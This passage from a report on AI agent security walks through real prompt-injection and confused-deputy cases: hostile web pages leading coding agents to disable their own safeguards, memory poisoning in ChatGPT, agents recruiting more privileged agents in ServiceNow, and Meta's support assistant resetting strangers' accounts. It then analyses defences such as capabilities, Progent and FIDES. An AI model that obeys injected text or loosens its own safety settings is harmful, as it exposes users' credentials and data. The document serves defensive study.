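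In the autumn, *AI Coding Assistants’ Built-In Browsers Open a Path to Developer Secrets* (Smith, 2026) reported a broader set of vulnerabilities in the browsers built into five popular coding tools: Cursor, Copilot, Codex, VS Code and Claude Desktop. These browsers let agents test the websites they build. Through the vulnerabilities, which the researchers call EMBRACE, hostile pages could steal credentials, read local files and get agents to disable their own safeguards. The last result is the most worrying, because if an agent is allowed to change its own safety settings, anyone who can steer the agent can change them too. The settings then offer little protection against the attacks they are meant to stop.

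### A browser agent and a click that nobody made

Claude for Chrome is a browser extension that lets Anthropic's model read web pages and act on them using the accounts the user is logged in to. In 2026, Manifold Security found that other extensions could start tasks in it. The Hacker News (2026) lists the targets as the user's Gmail, Calendar, and latest Google Doc, including its comments. The attacking extension must already be able to run a script on Anthropic's website, which many extensions can do because users routinely grant them access to every page.

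The flaw follows an earlier one called ClaudeBleed, which let another extension send Claude any instruction. In May, Anthropic responded by restricting outside callers to a fixed set of tasks. According to *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026), there were nine tasks, and Claude for Chrome waited for a click before running any of them but still did not check that a person had made the click.

Anthropic's change was an improvement because attackers could no longer write their own instructions, but the nine tasks they could still trigger included reading private mail. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* says the patch changed what could be asked, "but not who could ask it". TechRadar's *'The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript'* reports that Manifold found the flaws still present in version 1.0.80, released on 7 July, eight updates after Manifold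 had reported them.

By default, the user must approve each task before Claude acts. Manifold therefore rated the flaw high severity in that mode and critical if the user had switched on "Act without asking", which lets the reading happen silently. But users may well approve a familiar built-in task when the approval box appears, particularly if they use the extension a lot.

In this attack, the attacker chooses one of Anthropic's own tasks, and the model carries out a legitimate instruction. The fault is in ordinary software that accepted a request without establishing who had made it. Because the attack involves no hostile text, a model that never followed an injected instruction would do the same thing. The low attack success rates in the previous section therefore don't show that a model is safe from this attack.

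### Text that stays in memory

Many assistants keep notes between conversations, such as the user's job or preferred writing style. If text from a stranger's document can get into those notes, the attack can still succeed after the document is closed.

Johann Rehberger, an independent security researcher, demonstrated such an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in September 2024. Reading a hostile page or document once was enough to place an instruction in ChatGPT's long-term memory. In every later conversation, the app sent the user's messages and ChatGPT's replies to Rehberger's server. As in EchoLeak, the data left through an image that the app fetched automatically. The attack borrowed little authority, because the assistant was only reading its own user's conversations, but the leak continued after the user had closed the original page.

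OpenAI stopped the theft by preventing the application from fetching such images. Rehberger pointed out that untrusted content could still write to the memory. An instruction stored this way could still, for example, cause the application to give the user false information.

In February 2026, Microsoft's security researchers reported more than fifty different prompts, from 31 companies, that tried to make AI assistants remember a company as a trusted source or recommend it first. The companies were ordinary businesses seeking an advantage over competitors, and they put the prompts behind buttons that offered to summarise a page with AI. Microsoft didn't establish how often the prompts worked, but it found them on public websites, so attempts to manipulate assistants' memory already happen outside the laboratory. Constantin counts poisoned memory among four separate ways of breaking agents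 that research teams published within ten days in July.

Memory can also undermine rules that apply to a single session. Meta's Rule of Two advises against letting an unsupervised agent combine untrusted text, sensitive access and outward action in one session. An agent might read a hostile page on Monday without access to anything sensitive, then open the customer database on Tuesday without reading anything from outside. Taken separately, each session follows the rule. But if the agent's notes carry an instruction from Monday's page into Tuesday's session, all three properties are present on Tuesday, and a developer who checks only that day's inputs will not notice.

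### An agent that asks another agent

Companies that run several agents often let them pass work to each other, so an attacker who can reach only the weakest agent may be able to use the others through it. Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni demonstrated this in November 2025 on ServiceNow, a platform that large organisations use to handle internal requests. Its Now Assist agents could discover and call each other by default.

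In Costello's demonstration, the attacker, a user with few rights, wrote instructions into a record such as a support ticket. Later, an employee with more rights asked a simple agent to deal with that record. The simple agent lacked the tools to carry out the instructions, so it enlisted a second agent that had those tools. The second agent worked with the employee's rights and could read and change other records, send email or raise the attacker's level of access. The attack succeeded even though ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was switched on.

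Surapani and colleagues described an imagined case in which an invoice agent handed a stranger's payment request to a finance agent, while Costello's case involved a commercial product with its standard settings. A developer who reviewed only the first agent in that product would have found it harmless because its own tools could do very little, but it was dangerous because of what it could ask a second agent to do. The second agent received the request from an agent it trusted, not directly from the ticket where the request began.

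ServiceNow replied that its agents were behaving as intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello recommended that customers require supervision for powerful agents and divide agents into separate teams by task. Dividing them changes the design, since an agent can't recruit another that it can't contact. But each customer has to do it, and those that keep the default settings get no benefit.

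### Known victims and criminal use

The clearest case with victims involves Cline, a popular coding assistant whose developers used an AI agent to sort problem reports posted on its public GitHub page. According to astral100's personal blog, an attacker posted a report on 28 January 2026 with a title that the agent would read. The agent had a minor job, but it ran inside the same automated system that built and released Cline, and that system held the credentials for publishing new versions.

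On 17 February, somebody used one of those credentials to publish an unauthorised version of Cline's command-line tool, which installed a second AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of users who updated. People downloaded this version about 4,000 times in roughly eight hours before Cline withdrew it. They had no dealings with the agent that the attacker manipulated. OpenClaw is not malicious software, so the harm was much smaller than it could have been. The security researcher Adnan Khan had described the weakness publicly eight days earlier, and Cline had already removed the sorting agent but had failed to cancel the right credential. Outsiders cannot be certain of every link between the January report and the February release.

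Other evidence from 2026 concerns attempted attacks. In March, Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reported finding live web pages with instructions hidden for AI systems, including one meant to get a fraudulent advertisement past an automated reviewer. In August, *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools to attack agents in this way. Criminals don't usually build tools for attacks they expect to be worthless, so they probably expect to make money from these. Neither report gives a basis for estimating how many thefts have succeeded.

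CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, entered "none" under exploitation in the vulnerability records for both EchoLeak and the Copilot Studio flaw. It made each entry within three days of the record's publication, so the entries reflect only what was known then. Microsoft has confirmed that EchoLeak affected no customers. Automatic forecasts add little. In November 2026, one widely used statistical model still gave EchoLeak about a 7% chance of exploitation, higher than for 94% of catalogued flaws, even though Microsoft had repaired it on its own servers a year and a half earlier.

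The lack of known victims is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed them. When a service runs on the vendor's own computers, the vendor can search its logs for a known pattern once a researcher has described it, so Microsoft's statement about EchoLeak deserves some weight. Victims would find an attack much harder to detect. In ShadowLeak, the data never crossed the targeted company's network. In the Azure DevOps attack, the logs would show a reviewer reading a wiki that the reviewer was entitled to read. Some successful attacks have probably gone unrecognised. Criminals may also have mostly stayed with stolen passwords and deceptive emails, which still work and don't depend on which assistant the victim uses. The public evidence isn't enough to tell how much each of these explains the lack of known victims.

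### Which repairs changed the design

Most vendors responded by blocking the specific way in or out that a researcher had demonstrated. These fixes help, and vendors can often make them within weeks, but they don't always prevent later attacks. SearchLeak affected Copilot a year after EchoLeak, and Manifold got past the restriction that Anthropic had added to Claude for Chrome in response to ClaudeBleed.

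A few responses changed what the agent could do, no matter who was directing it. Salesforce required a person to approve every email action, and Cline removed the agent that read strangers' reports. Customers can also block outside email from reaching Copilot and follow Costello's advice to separate ServiceNow's agents, but they have to make those changes themselves. Anthropic's fixed list of tasks partly fits this group, because it reduced the authority available to an outside caller without identifying the caller.

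The table leaves out 0DIN's laboratory demonstration. All the cases in the table are flaws in live products, and only the Cline flaw has known victims.

| Case | Entry point | Borrowed authority | Effect | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2025) | Email from outside | Employee's access to mail, files and chats | Private data left through an automatically fetched image | Closed the path; an option to exclude outside email changes the design |
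| SearchLeak, Microsoft 365 Copilot (2026) | Link that the user clicks | The same employee access | Theft of emails, files and login codes | Closed the path |
| ShareLeak, Copilot Studio (2026) | Field in a SharePoint form | Access that the developer gave the agent | Data left through an email action | Closed one path, perhaps incompletely |
| Agentforce (2026) | Public lead form | Access that the company gave the agent | Data theft | Closed the path and changed the design: a person confirms email actions by default |
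| Azure DevOps (2026) | Undisplayed text in a pull request | Reviewer's access to other projects | Agent read another project's wiki and posted it back | Marking the missed text would close one path |
| Claude for Chrome (2026) | Another browser extension | User's logged-in accounts | Tasks that read mail, documents and calendar | Partial change of design: fixed list of tasks, but no check on the caller as of July |
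| ChatGPT memory (2024) | Web page or document, stored in memory | Access to the user's later conversations | Continuing leak of those conversations | Closed the exit; memory stayed open to untrusted text |
| ServiceNow Now Assist (2025) | Text in a record such as a ticket | Rights of the employee who started the task, through a second agent | Records read or changed, access raised | Clearer documentation; customers can change the design by separating agents |
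| Cline (2026) | Public problem report | Release system's publishing credential | Unauthorised version downloaded about 4,000 times | Changed the design: Cline removed the agent, but first cancelled the wrong credential |

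## Whose permissions should an agent use?

In the attacks through documents and web pages, the outsider wrote something and waited for an agent to read it, but an outsider can also ask an agent directly. In the spring of 2026, people took over thousands of other people's Instagram accounts by asking Meta's support assistant to help them get in.

### Meta's support assistant

Meta's High Touch Support assistant helped people who were locked out of Instagram by emailing them a link to set a new password. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general, explains that the system did not properly check whether the email address a person gave was the one registered to the account. A stranger could therefore have the link for someone else's account sent to a new address, set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which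 requires a second proof of identity such as a code from a phone.

Meta dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, and reports that 20,225 people were affected (Office of the Maine Attorney General, *Data Breach Notices*, 2026). Meta told Nebraska that it disabled the tool on the day it identified the attacks and that it cancelled the outstanding links. Some people reported that takeovers continued into the following week (Whittaker, *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, 2026).

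*In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked* (Isaac and Tan, 2026) cites internal documents with a larger total of about 34,000 affected accounts, 20,000 of which attackers breached. Attackers probably reset the passwords of the others but failed to log in. They changed the user names of more than 3,500 accounts. The Obama White House account, the best known in the press coverage, may not belong in the count. Meta confirmed that the account was hacked but disputed that the hackers used this method, according to The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts*.

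Meta wrote that the tool "functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in separate code, but Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*, drawing on experts who spoke to Reuters, blames companies for giving sweeping authority to systems that people can manipulate. Meta is right about where the check belonged, since comparing two email addresses is a job for ordinary software. Nobody had to trick the model, because the tool was meant to send reset links, and even a model with perfect resistance to prompt injection would have sent them. But Meta had also connected a chat open to anyone to a system that could reset any password, and had relied on that one comparison to prevent unauthorized resets.

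Meta's system did not check the agent's rights against the caller's. An unverified caller is entitled, at most, to have a link sent to the registered address, but the assistant could have one sent to any address. All four conditions for a confused deputy hold here. The email address played the same part as the file name that a user typed into Hardy's compiler, because the stranger chose the address and Meta's system used its own authority to act on it.

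Meta promised to verify addresses against existing account information before relaunching the tool. It could instead have the software look up the registered address rather than accept one from the caller. That would remove the need to verify addresses, but people who have lost both their password and access to their old mailbox would be locked out unless they had another way to prove who they are.

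### One request, three sets of permissions

Suppose a telephone company's AI support agent can look up customer records. An employee who handles the northern region is working on a complaint from customer 4127, who says the company billed him twice. The employee asks the agent to read the customer's record and emails and draft a reply. Whether the database releases the record depends on whose permissions the agent presents.

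The simplest arrangement is a *service account*, an identity that belongs to the agent itself. Because the agent has to serve every employee, the account can usually read every customer's record. Every request reaches the database under the same identity, whether it came from a northern employee, a southern one, or a member of the public who has found the chat window. The program around the model has to distinguish between them, and if a developer leaves out that check, the database won't block improper requests. Meta's assistant had this weakness.

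With *delegated permissions*, the agent acts as the employee. It presents a token, a piece of data issued after the employee logged in, and the database applies the employee's rights. If a southern employee asks for record 4127, the database refuses, and the log shows the employee's name.

A *task permission* covers only what the current job needs, such as reading record 4127 for the next half hour. Trusted software issues it when the employee opens the complaint, after checking that the employee may see that record. Without that check, the task permission would have the same fault as the service account, on a smaller scale.

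| What somebody tries | Service account | Employee's delegated permissions | Task permission for record 4127 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A southern employee asks for record 4127 | Succeeds unless the agent's program checks | Refused | Refused when the software issues permissions |
| Text in the customer's email leads the agent to open record 5830, also northern | Succeeds | Succeeds | Refused |
| The same text leads the agent to open payroll data | Refused if the account lacks access | Refused if the employee lacks access | Refused |
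| The same text leads the agent to misstate record 4127 in the reply | Succeeds | Succeeds | Succeeds |

Delegated permissions fail in the second row because the database checks only whether the employee may open record 5830, not who wrote the email. The employee may open it, so the database allows the request. EchoLeak, SearchLeak and the Azure DevOps attack all worked this way.

Delegation can make a misled agent more dangerous. An agent with a finance director's permissions can reach whatever the director can, which may be far more than a restricted service account could. A company that switches from service accounts to delegation to stop employees from prying should therefore expect no added protection from hostile documents, and perhaps somewhat less protection than before. Delegation also doesn't help a support tool like Meta's, because someone locked out of an account has no login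 to delegate.

The task permission protects better against malicious documents, provided that someone sets its scope before the agent reads them. In the example, the record number comes from the complaint the employee opened. If the model instead chose the record after reading the customer's email, an attacker could use the email to influence that choice, and the permission would then cover the record the attacker wanted.

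### Capabilities

The idea behind task permissions dates to *Programming Semantics for Multiprogrammed Computations* (1966), in which Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn described how several programs could safely share one computer. In their design, each running computation has a list of capabilities. Each capability points to an object, such as a segment of memory, and specifies what the computation may do with it. The program refers to a capability by its position in the list. The operating system keeps the list where the program can't edit it, so the program can use the capabilities it has but can't make up new ones.

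Most systems instead attach a list of permitted users to each file. When a program asks for a file by name, the system checks whose permissions the program is running with. Anyone can give a file's name, so the name alone doesn't grant access, and the authority has to come from somewhere else. At Tymshare it came from the compiler's licence, which was unrelated to the user who had typed the name.

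A capability both identifies an object and grants the right to use it. A user who wants debugging output gives the compiler a capability to write to a particular file. Users have no capability for the billing file, so they can't pass one on. The compiler uses the user's capability to write debugging output and its own capability to write to the statistics file, so it never has to work out which authority applies. Its programmers also don't have to account for the billing file, or any other sensitive file that might later be added to the same directory.

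Mark Miller and Jonathan Shapiro pointed out in *Paradigm Regained* (2003) that Unix users already do something similar. The usual copy command receives two file names and opens both files itself, so it needs permission to open anything the user can. But when a user redirects a program's output to a file, the command shell opens the file and passes the open connection to the program, which can then write to the file without needing permission to open files itself.

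The holder of a capability can pass it on, and can narrow it first. Someone with full access to a folder might hand over the right to read one document in it. This matters when agents pass work to each other. In Surapani and colleagues' example, an invoice agent passed a stranger's payment request to a finance agent. Under a strict capability design, the invoice agent would hold only a right to read, so it could not pass on a right to pay. The finance agent would have to refuse any payment request that arrived without a capability to pay. If it used its own standing right to pay whenever another agent asked, it would be a confused deputy again, even if the rest of the system worked correctly.

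### Revocation and confinement

Critics have long objected that capabilities are hard to revoke. An administrator can remove a user's access by deleting their entry from a file's access list, but a capability may have been passed among many users, and the file has no record of who holds it.

David Redell gave the standard reply in 1974. The owner of a capability shares access to a small intermediary that forwards each request, rather than sharing the capability itself. When the owner switches off the intermediary, everyone who received access through it loses that access. This works, but the owner has to set up the intermediary before sharing. It also doesn't help an auditor find out who can open a given file today, which a list on the file shows directly.

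The other classic objection concerns confinement, a term from Butler Lampson's 1973 paper on stopping a program from leaking the data it works on. In 1984, Earl Boebert argued that an unmodified capability machine could not enforce the military rule against copying secrets to a less secret place. His argument was roughly that a program with high clearance, which may read lower-level files but not write to them, could get around the rule with help from an accomplice at the lower level. The accomplice stores in a file a capability to write at that level. The high-level program reads the file, acquires the capability and uses it to send secrets down.

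Miller, Ka-Ping Yee and Shapiro answered both objections in *Capability Myths Demolished* (2003). Boebert's argument works only if a program can pick up a capability by reading data. Many capability systems keep capabilities separate from data, so reading a file never gives a program a usable right. A program can then receive a capability only from a holder that already has a connection for passing capabilities to that program. Controlling the initial connections therefore makes it possible to prove limits on where rights will spread.

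The reply holds for rights but is weaker for information. A program that holds a secret and has a legitimate way to send data out, as most office agents do, can send the secret. Separating capabilities from bytes does not prevent this.

Boebert's premise, that a right can be copied as data, also holds for many agents. Many web systems represent a right as a long random string, and whoever has the string has the right. If such a string enters the model's conversation, an instruction in a hostile email may lead the model to repeat it. An agent's program therefore has to keep the string out of the conversation and give the model only a label such as "the current customer record".

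Even then, capabilities protect an agent less well than they would have protected the compiler. The compiler kept the user's file and the statistics file in separate variables, and its code determined which one each write used. In a model, any text in the conversation can influence any tool call. Someone who emails the user holds no capabilities, but the email can refer to "the mailbox", and the agent holds a capability for it. Within a single task, the agent's capabilities therefore work like ambient authority for anyone whose text the model reads. They still limit the agent to what the task needs, so they help more when the task needs fewer of them.

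### Progent's rules for tool calls

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies the same principle of least privilege to existing agents without rebuilding them. Progent is a program that sits between an agent and its tools and checks each call against a policy. Each rule in the policy allows or forbids calls to one tool when the arguments meet certain conditions. For example, a rule might allow Slack messages only if the recipient is "alice". Progent applies the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. If a call is blocked, the agent receives an error message and can continue with the rest of the task.

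Nobody could write such a policy by hand for every request, so a language model writes the initial policy from the user's request and the list of tools, before the agent has read anything untrusted. But agents often learn what a task requires only as they work, so the model may also propose changes after a tool call. Those proposals are risky because the result of the call may contain an attack.

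Shi and colleagues handle this with a test that involves no language model. Write $A(P)$ for the set of tool calls that a policy $P$ allows. A proposed policy $P'$ is a narrowing if

$$A(P') \subseteq A(P),$$

and an expansion otherwise. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, looks for a call that $P'$ allows and $P$ does not. If no such call exists, Progent adopts the new policy automatically. If there is one, the change needs approval, even if the new policy also removes a hundred other permissions. Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can therefore only shrink or stay the same:

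$$A(P^{(0)}) \supseteq A(P^{(1)}) \supseteq A(P^{(2)}) \supseteq \dots$$

In their main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever is on a to-do list that Alice has emailed.

1. The initial policy allows one thing, a search for that email.
2. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user's Slack. The model proposes rules for reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting messages. This is an expansion, and somebody approves it.
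3. The agent finds the Slack name. The model proposes to restrict messages to that name, which is a narrowing and takes effect at once.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If this fools the agent but not the model that writes the policy, Progent blocks the call because no rule allows sending email. If it fools both, the proposed rule is an expansion, and the approver can refuse it.

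The solver can't distinguish Alice's list from the stranger's instruction, because both arrived in a tool result and both led to a request for more permissions. It guarantees only that permissions don't expand without approval. Any further protection depends on whoever approves the request.

On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the policy writer, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% and kept utility about the same. Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in this test, to imitate a careless user, so the guarantee did not contribute to the result. The result shows mainly that GPT-4o wrote good policies against a fixed set of attacks. The attack success rate was even lower when they refused all expansions, and it was zero when a person reviewed each one. Only 6% of updates were expansions, so a reviewer would have had few to check.

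A policy that never changed after the user's request brought the rate down to 2.5%, which is most of the improvement, and no hostile text can have influenced that policy. AgentDojo suits this approach because many of its tasks state their goal clearly at the outset, so the policy writer can tell which tools to allow without seeing any email. In every task, Shi and colleagues also allowed non-sensitive tools that only read data, so the AgentDojo result doesn't show how well the rules would stop an agent from reading too much.

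Progent was slightly less effective on ASB, another benchmark, where it reduced the attack success rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Most of the attacks that still succeeded used tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. Rules handwritten by people who knew which tools to trust stopped those attacks too. Progent has less to prevent when an agent already resists injection. With Claude Sonnet 4, it reduced the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 6.8% to 0.5%.

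*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) argues that hostile text in a tool result may cause Progent's update step to loosen the policy. This criticism seems to concern an earlier version, and the solver now catches such changes. The criticism still applies to anyone who runs Progent with automatic approval, which is the most convenient setting.

With Progent, the model names a tool and a recipient in plain text, and separate software checks whether the policy permits the combination. A capability in Dennis and Van Horn's sense would both name the action and permit it, so Progent's rules are not capabilities. The practical difference is small for one user and one short task, because a rule that allows messages only to Alice permits the same calls as a capability for messaging Alice. The difference is larger when an agent serves several people in one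 session, because a rule that allows an action for one of them allows it for all, whereas a capability comes with a particular request.

CaMeL, a two-model design, uses "capabilities" in a third sense, to mean tags on each piece of data that record where it came from and who may read it. These tags give their holder no right to do anything and are closer to the integrity and confidentiality labels of information-flow control. Readers who see "capabilities" in a description of an agent product may need to check which sense the developer means.

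### The confused deputy in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting agents to tools. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million monthly downloads of MCP's software kits. An MCP server offers tools, and an MCP client, which is part of the agent's program, calls them.

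MCP uses OAuth for permissions, the system behind the screens where you allow or refuse an application access to your calendar. The user logs in to an authorisation server and approves the request, and the server issues the application a token with limited rights. The application never receives the password.

The Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* describes a confused deputy that can arise when an MCP server acts as a go-between for clients and an outside service. The go-between uses the same identity with that service for every client. Once a user has granted the go-between access, the service may store that consent in the user's browser and not ask again. If the go-between also lets any client register itself, an attacker can register one and get the user to click a link. The service then skips its consent screen because of the stored consent, and the attacker's client gains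 access to the user's account.

In this attack, as at Tymshare, the fault is that the go-between uses authority it obtained for one party to act for another. The attack involves no language model, so it doesn't depend on hostile text misleading one.

The current remedy is to get the user's consent for each client. The go-between must keep a record of which clients each user has approved and check it before contacting the outside service. Its own consent page must name the client, list the permissions requested and show where the access will be sent. The version of MCP dated 28 July 2026 also deprecates the automatic registration that the attack relies on, though servers that still support it remain exposed. The Agentic AI Foundation describes the version's authorisation changes as refinements, not new concepts, which seems fair, since OAuth's designers would have expected consent for each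 client.

A related rule in the Model Context Protocol's *Security Considerations* forbids servers from passing along the tokens they receive. A server must reject any token not issued specifically for it, and must obtain a separate one for any service it calls. Otherwise a token stolen from one service would also work on others, and the last service in the chain would log requests under the wrong caller.

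The Model Context Protocol (MCP) departs from the capability tradition in how it treats handles. A server that has to remember something between requests, such as a shopping cart, gives the client a handle for it, and the client returns the handle as an ordinary argument of a tool call. In a capability system, holding an unguessable handle could itself be the right to use the cart. MCP guidance forbids this and recommends that servers tie each handle to the logged-in user, since an attacker may obtain or guess one. This is sensible for agents because their tool arguments pass through the model's conversation. But it brings back a check on the user's identity, and an agent misled by a document will still pass that check because it acts as the logged-in user.

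The guidance also recommends starting with few permissions and adding more when an operation needs them, but two details weaken this. If a server doesn't specify which permissions an operation needs, the client requests all those the server advertises, leaving the user and the authorisation server to reduce them. When a client later requests more permissions, it should also request all the ones it requested before, so that it doesn't lose any. An agent's token therefore tends to accumulate permissions over a long session, whereas Progent also removes them as the details of a task become clear.

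None of these rules addresses the email that misleads an agent. In that case, the user has approved the client, the token is valid and meant for that server, and the operation is within the token's permissions.

### Misusing what the task allows

An attacker can still try to misuse the actions an agent is permitted to take, however narrow the permission. Shi and colleagues exclude such attacks from what Progent is meant to stop, such as text that leads a shopping agent to prefer the attacker's product among several valid options, since buying a product is part of the agent's task. They also exclude attacks on what the agent writes rather than what it does. In the example of Alice's list, the policy fixes who receives the Slack message but not what it says, because nobody can specify a summary before the agent has written it. A hostile email could still make that summary false.

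The telephone company has the same problem. If the employee's task includes correcting the bill, the task permission must cover a refund to customer 4127. That customer wrote the emails the agent reads and would also receive the money. A limit on the amount would reduce the loss, but an undeserved refund below the limit would still be a permitted action on the permitted record.

Tighter rules can't always stop an agent from paying the wrong account. A user may ask an agent to pay an attached bill that contains the account number. No rule can name the right account before the agent reads the bill, and a rule that names it afterwards is only as trustworthy as the bill. Software that checks the payment would need to know that the number came from an attachment rather than from the user or the company's own list of suppliers, and neither a permission nor a rule about arguments records that.

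## Can tracking the origin of data block harmful actions?

Information-flow control labels each piece of data with its origin, keeps the labels attached as programs copy and combine the data, and allows or refuses actions based on the labels. Payment software can therefore check whether an account number came from the user or from an attached bill.

Dorothy Denning set out the mathematics in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow* (1976), where every value has a security class and an ordering of the classes determines where the value may flow. Early work was mostly about keeping secrets, but in 1977 Kenneth Biba applied the same approach to trustworthiness. *SPA* (2026) states the modern form of both rules: sensitive data should not flow to anyone who isn't authorised to receive it, and untrustworthy data should not influence an action that requires trustworthy input. An email that leads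 an agent to make a payment breaks Biba's rule, even if no secret leaves the company.

### How labels combine

A confidentiality label records who may read a piece of data, and an integrity label records who could have influenced it. In the simplest scheme, data is either public or secret, and either trusted or untrusted. Secret ranks above public and untrusted ranks above trusted, so a higher label means more restrictions. When a program combines two pieces of data, the result gets the *join* of their labels, written $\sqcup$, which is the lowest label at least as restrictive as both. Anything derived from secret data is therefore secret, and anything derived from untrusted data is untrusted.

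Labels can also be sets of people. Suppose the permitted readers of one text are $R_1 = \{A,B,C\}$ and those of another are $R_2 = \{B,C,D\}$. A summary of both texts could reveal either, so only people who may read both may read the summary:

$$R_1 \sqcup R_2 = R_1 \cap R_2 = \{B,C\}.$$

For integrity, the set contains everyone who could have written part of the data. If the possible writers are $W_1 = \{A,B,C\}$ for one text and $W_2 = \{B,C,D\}$ for the other, any of the four people could have influenced the summary:

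$$W_1 \sqcup W_2 = W_1 \cup W_2 = \{A,B,C,D\}.$$

Combining data can only shrink the set of readers and enlarge the set of writers. Relaxing a label takes a deliberate step, called declassification for confidentiality and endorsement for integrity.

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example with no attacker. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered emails. One, from Priya, contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the sales but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes can be read only by {Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}, so it can't reply to Marco without approval. If Priya had copied Marco in on her email, the agent could reply to him without approval.

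### FIDES and its two policies

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built such labels into an agent called FIDES. The labels pass through the agent loop as follows.

1. The user's request and the developer's instructions start out trusted and public.
2. When a tool returns a result, software around the tool labels it, either as a whole or field by field. The date of an email may be trusted when its body is not.
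3. The program adds the result to the conversation and joins the result's label to the conversation's label.
4. The model's next output gets the label of the whole conversation. Nobody can trace exactly which input words influenced which output words, so the program assumes that all of them did.
5. If the output is a tool call, ordinary software compares its labels with a policy before running the tool. It blocks the call if the labels don't satisfy the policy.
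6. If the call goes ahead, its result gets the join of the labels on the call, its arguments and whatever data the tool read.

The check never considers how the text is worded, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing an instruction.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. Under the *trusted-context policy*, a consequential action may run only if the call and all its arguments are trusted. Under the *permitted-readers policy*, a call may send data through a channel only if everyone who can read the channel is also allowed to read the data.

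In the project-email example, the agent is summarising emails for the user's manager when it reads an outsider's instruction to send out a private message. Suppose a colleague's email is trusted and its permitted readers are {user, colleague, manager}, while the outsider's email is untrusted and its permitted readers are {user, outsider}. After the agent reads both, the conversation is untrusted and its only permitted reader is the user. If the model follows the outsider's instruction, both policies block the call, because the conversation is untrusted and the outsider may not read the private message.

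Both policies also block the summary the user asked for, because the context is still untrusted when the model tries to write to the manager, and the manager isn't a permitted reader of the outsider's email. One untrusted email therefore blocks every later consequential action.

Each policy is weaker alone than combined with the other. The permitted-readers policy would let the outsider's email make the agent delete messages, since deletion sends nothing to anyone. The trusted-context policy lets a user deliberately share confidential data with someone new but prevents untrusted text from triggering the sharing, a property security researchers call robust declassification. In tests, Costa and colleagues allowed an agent to send an email if either policy was satisfied, but required both before it could add people to a calendar event.

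### Variables and narrow answers

FIDES keeps the conversation trusted by keeping untrusted text out of it. When part of a tool result has a more restrictive label than the conversation, FIDES stores that part in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name. The model can still see the trusted parts and pass the variable to another tool. If the task requires reading the hidden text, FIDES uses a separate, quarantined model that has no tools, as Willison proposed in 2023.

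In the project-email example, the main model would have the quarantined model summarise the hidden emails. The summary would go into another variable, and the main model would request a message to the manager containing that variable. The decision to send the message depends only on the user's request, so the outsider can't redirect it. But the outsider's email can still distort the summary. Costa and colleagues describe an email that makes the quarantined model return an empty summary.

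Variables aren't enough when the agent's next action depends on the hidden text. In one of Costa and colleagues' tasks, the user asks the agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if any of them contains a meeting request. FIDES can handle it in five steps:

1. The main model requests the three emails, and the program stores their text in a variable.
2. The main model asks the quarantined model whether there is a meeting request, and the program restricts the answer to true or false.
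3. The program shows the answer to the main model.
4. If the answer is true, the quarantined model extracts the date, time and participants into a second variable.
5. The main model calls the calendar tool with that variable.

The yes-or-no answer came from untrusted emails, so strictly speaking the conversation is no longer trusted. FIDES therefore adds the type of the answer to its label. A true-or-false answer carries at most one bit of information and a choice among $m$ options at most $\log_2 m$ bits, whereas free text has no such limit. A policy can accept a true-or-false answer and still refuse free text from the same emails.

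A yes-or-no answer is too short to carry an instruction to the main model, but an outsider can still use it to choose between actions the agent is prepared to take. Twenty such answers together can distinguish about a million cases. The label doesn't record how many answers the model has seen, because combining two yes-or-no labels gives another yes-or-no label. A cautious developer would therefore need to limit the number of questions as well as the size of each answer.

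### The AgentDojo test

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES and a basic agent on AgentDojo with GPT-4o. With policy checks, no attacks succeeded against either agent. Without them, 152 attacks succeeded against the basic agent and 21 against FIDES, because nothing stopped the model in FIDES from revealing a variable to itself and then following what it read. The checks were therefore responsible for blocking every attack, and the variables mainly helped the agent complete more tasks under those checks.

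The labels in this test were close to ideal. Costa and colleagues marked a field as untrusted if any of AgentDojo's attacks used it, so no attack could arrive through a field wrongly marked as trusted. They also inspected the successes AgentDojo reported and discounted some of them, either because the policy had already blocked the call or because it allowed the injected action, such as a Slack message that revealed nothing new to its readers. Other discounted attacks only changed the agent's text, for example by adding praise for a hotel. The zero therefore means that no attack broke the policies, but an attack can mislead a user without breaking them.

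The checks reduced utility considerably. The table shows the percentage of user tasks completed when there was no attack.

| Setting | Basic agent, no checks (GPT-4o) | Basic agent, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (GPT-4o) | FIDES, checks (o1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office workspace | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 | 64.5 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 | 68.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 56.2 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 | 54.3 |

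Averaged over the four settings, FIDES completed about 8 percentage points more tasks than the basic agent with the same checks. With o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, the advantage rose to about 16 points, but FIDES still completed 61% of tasks, compared with 84% for a basic o1 agent without protection.

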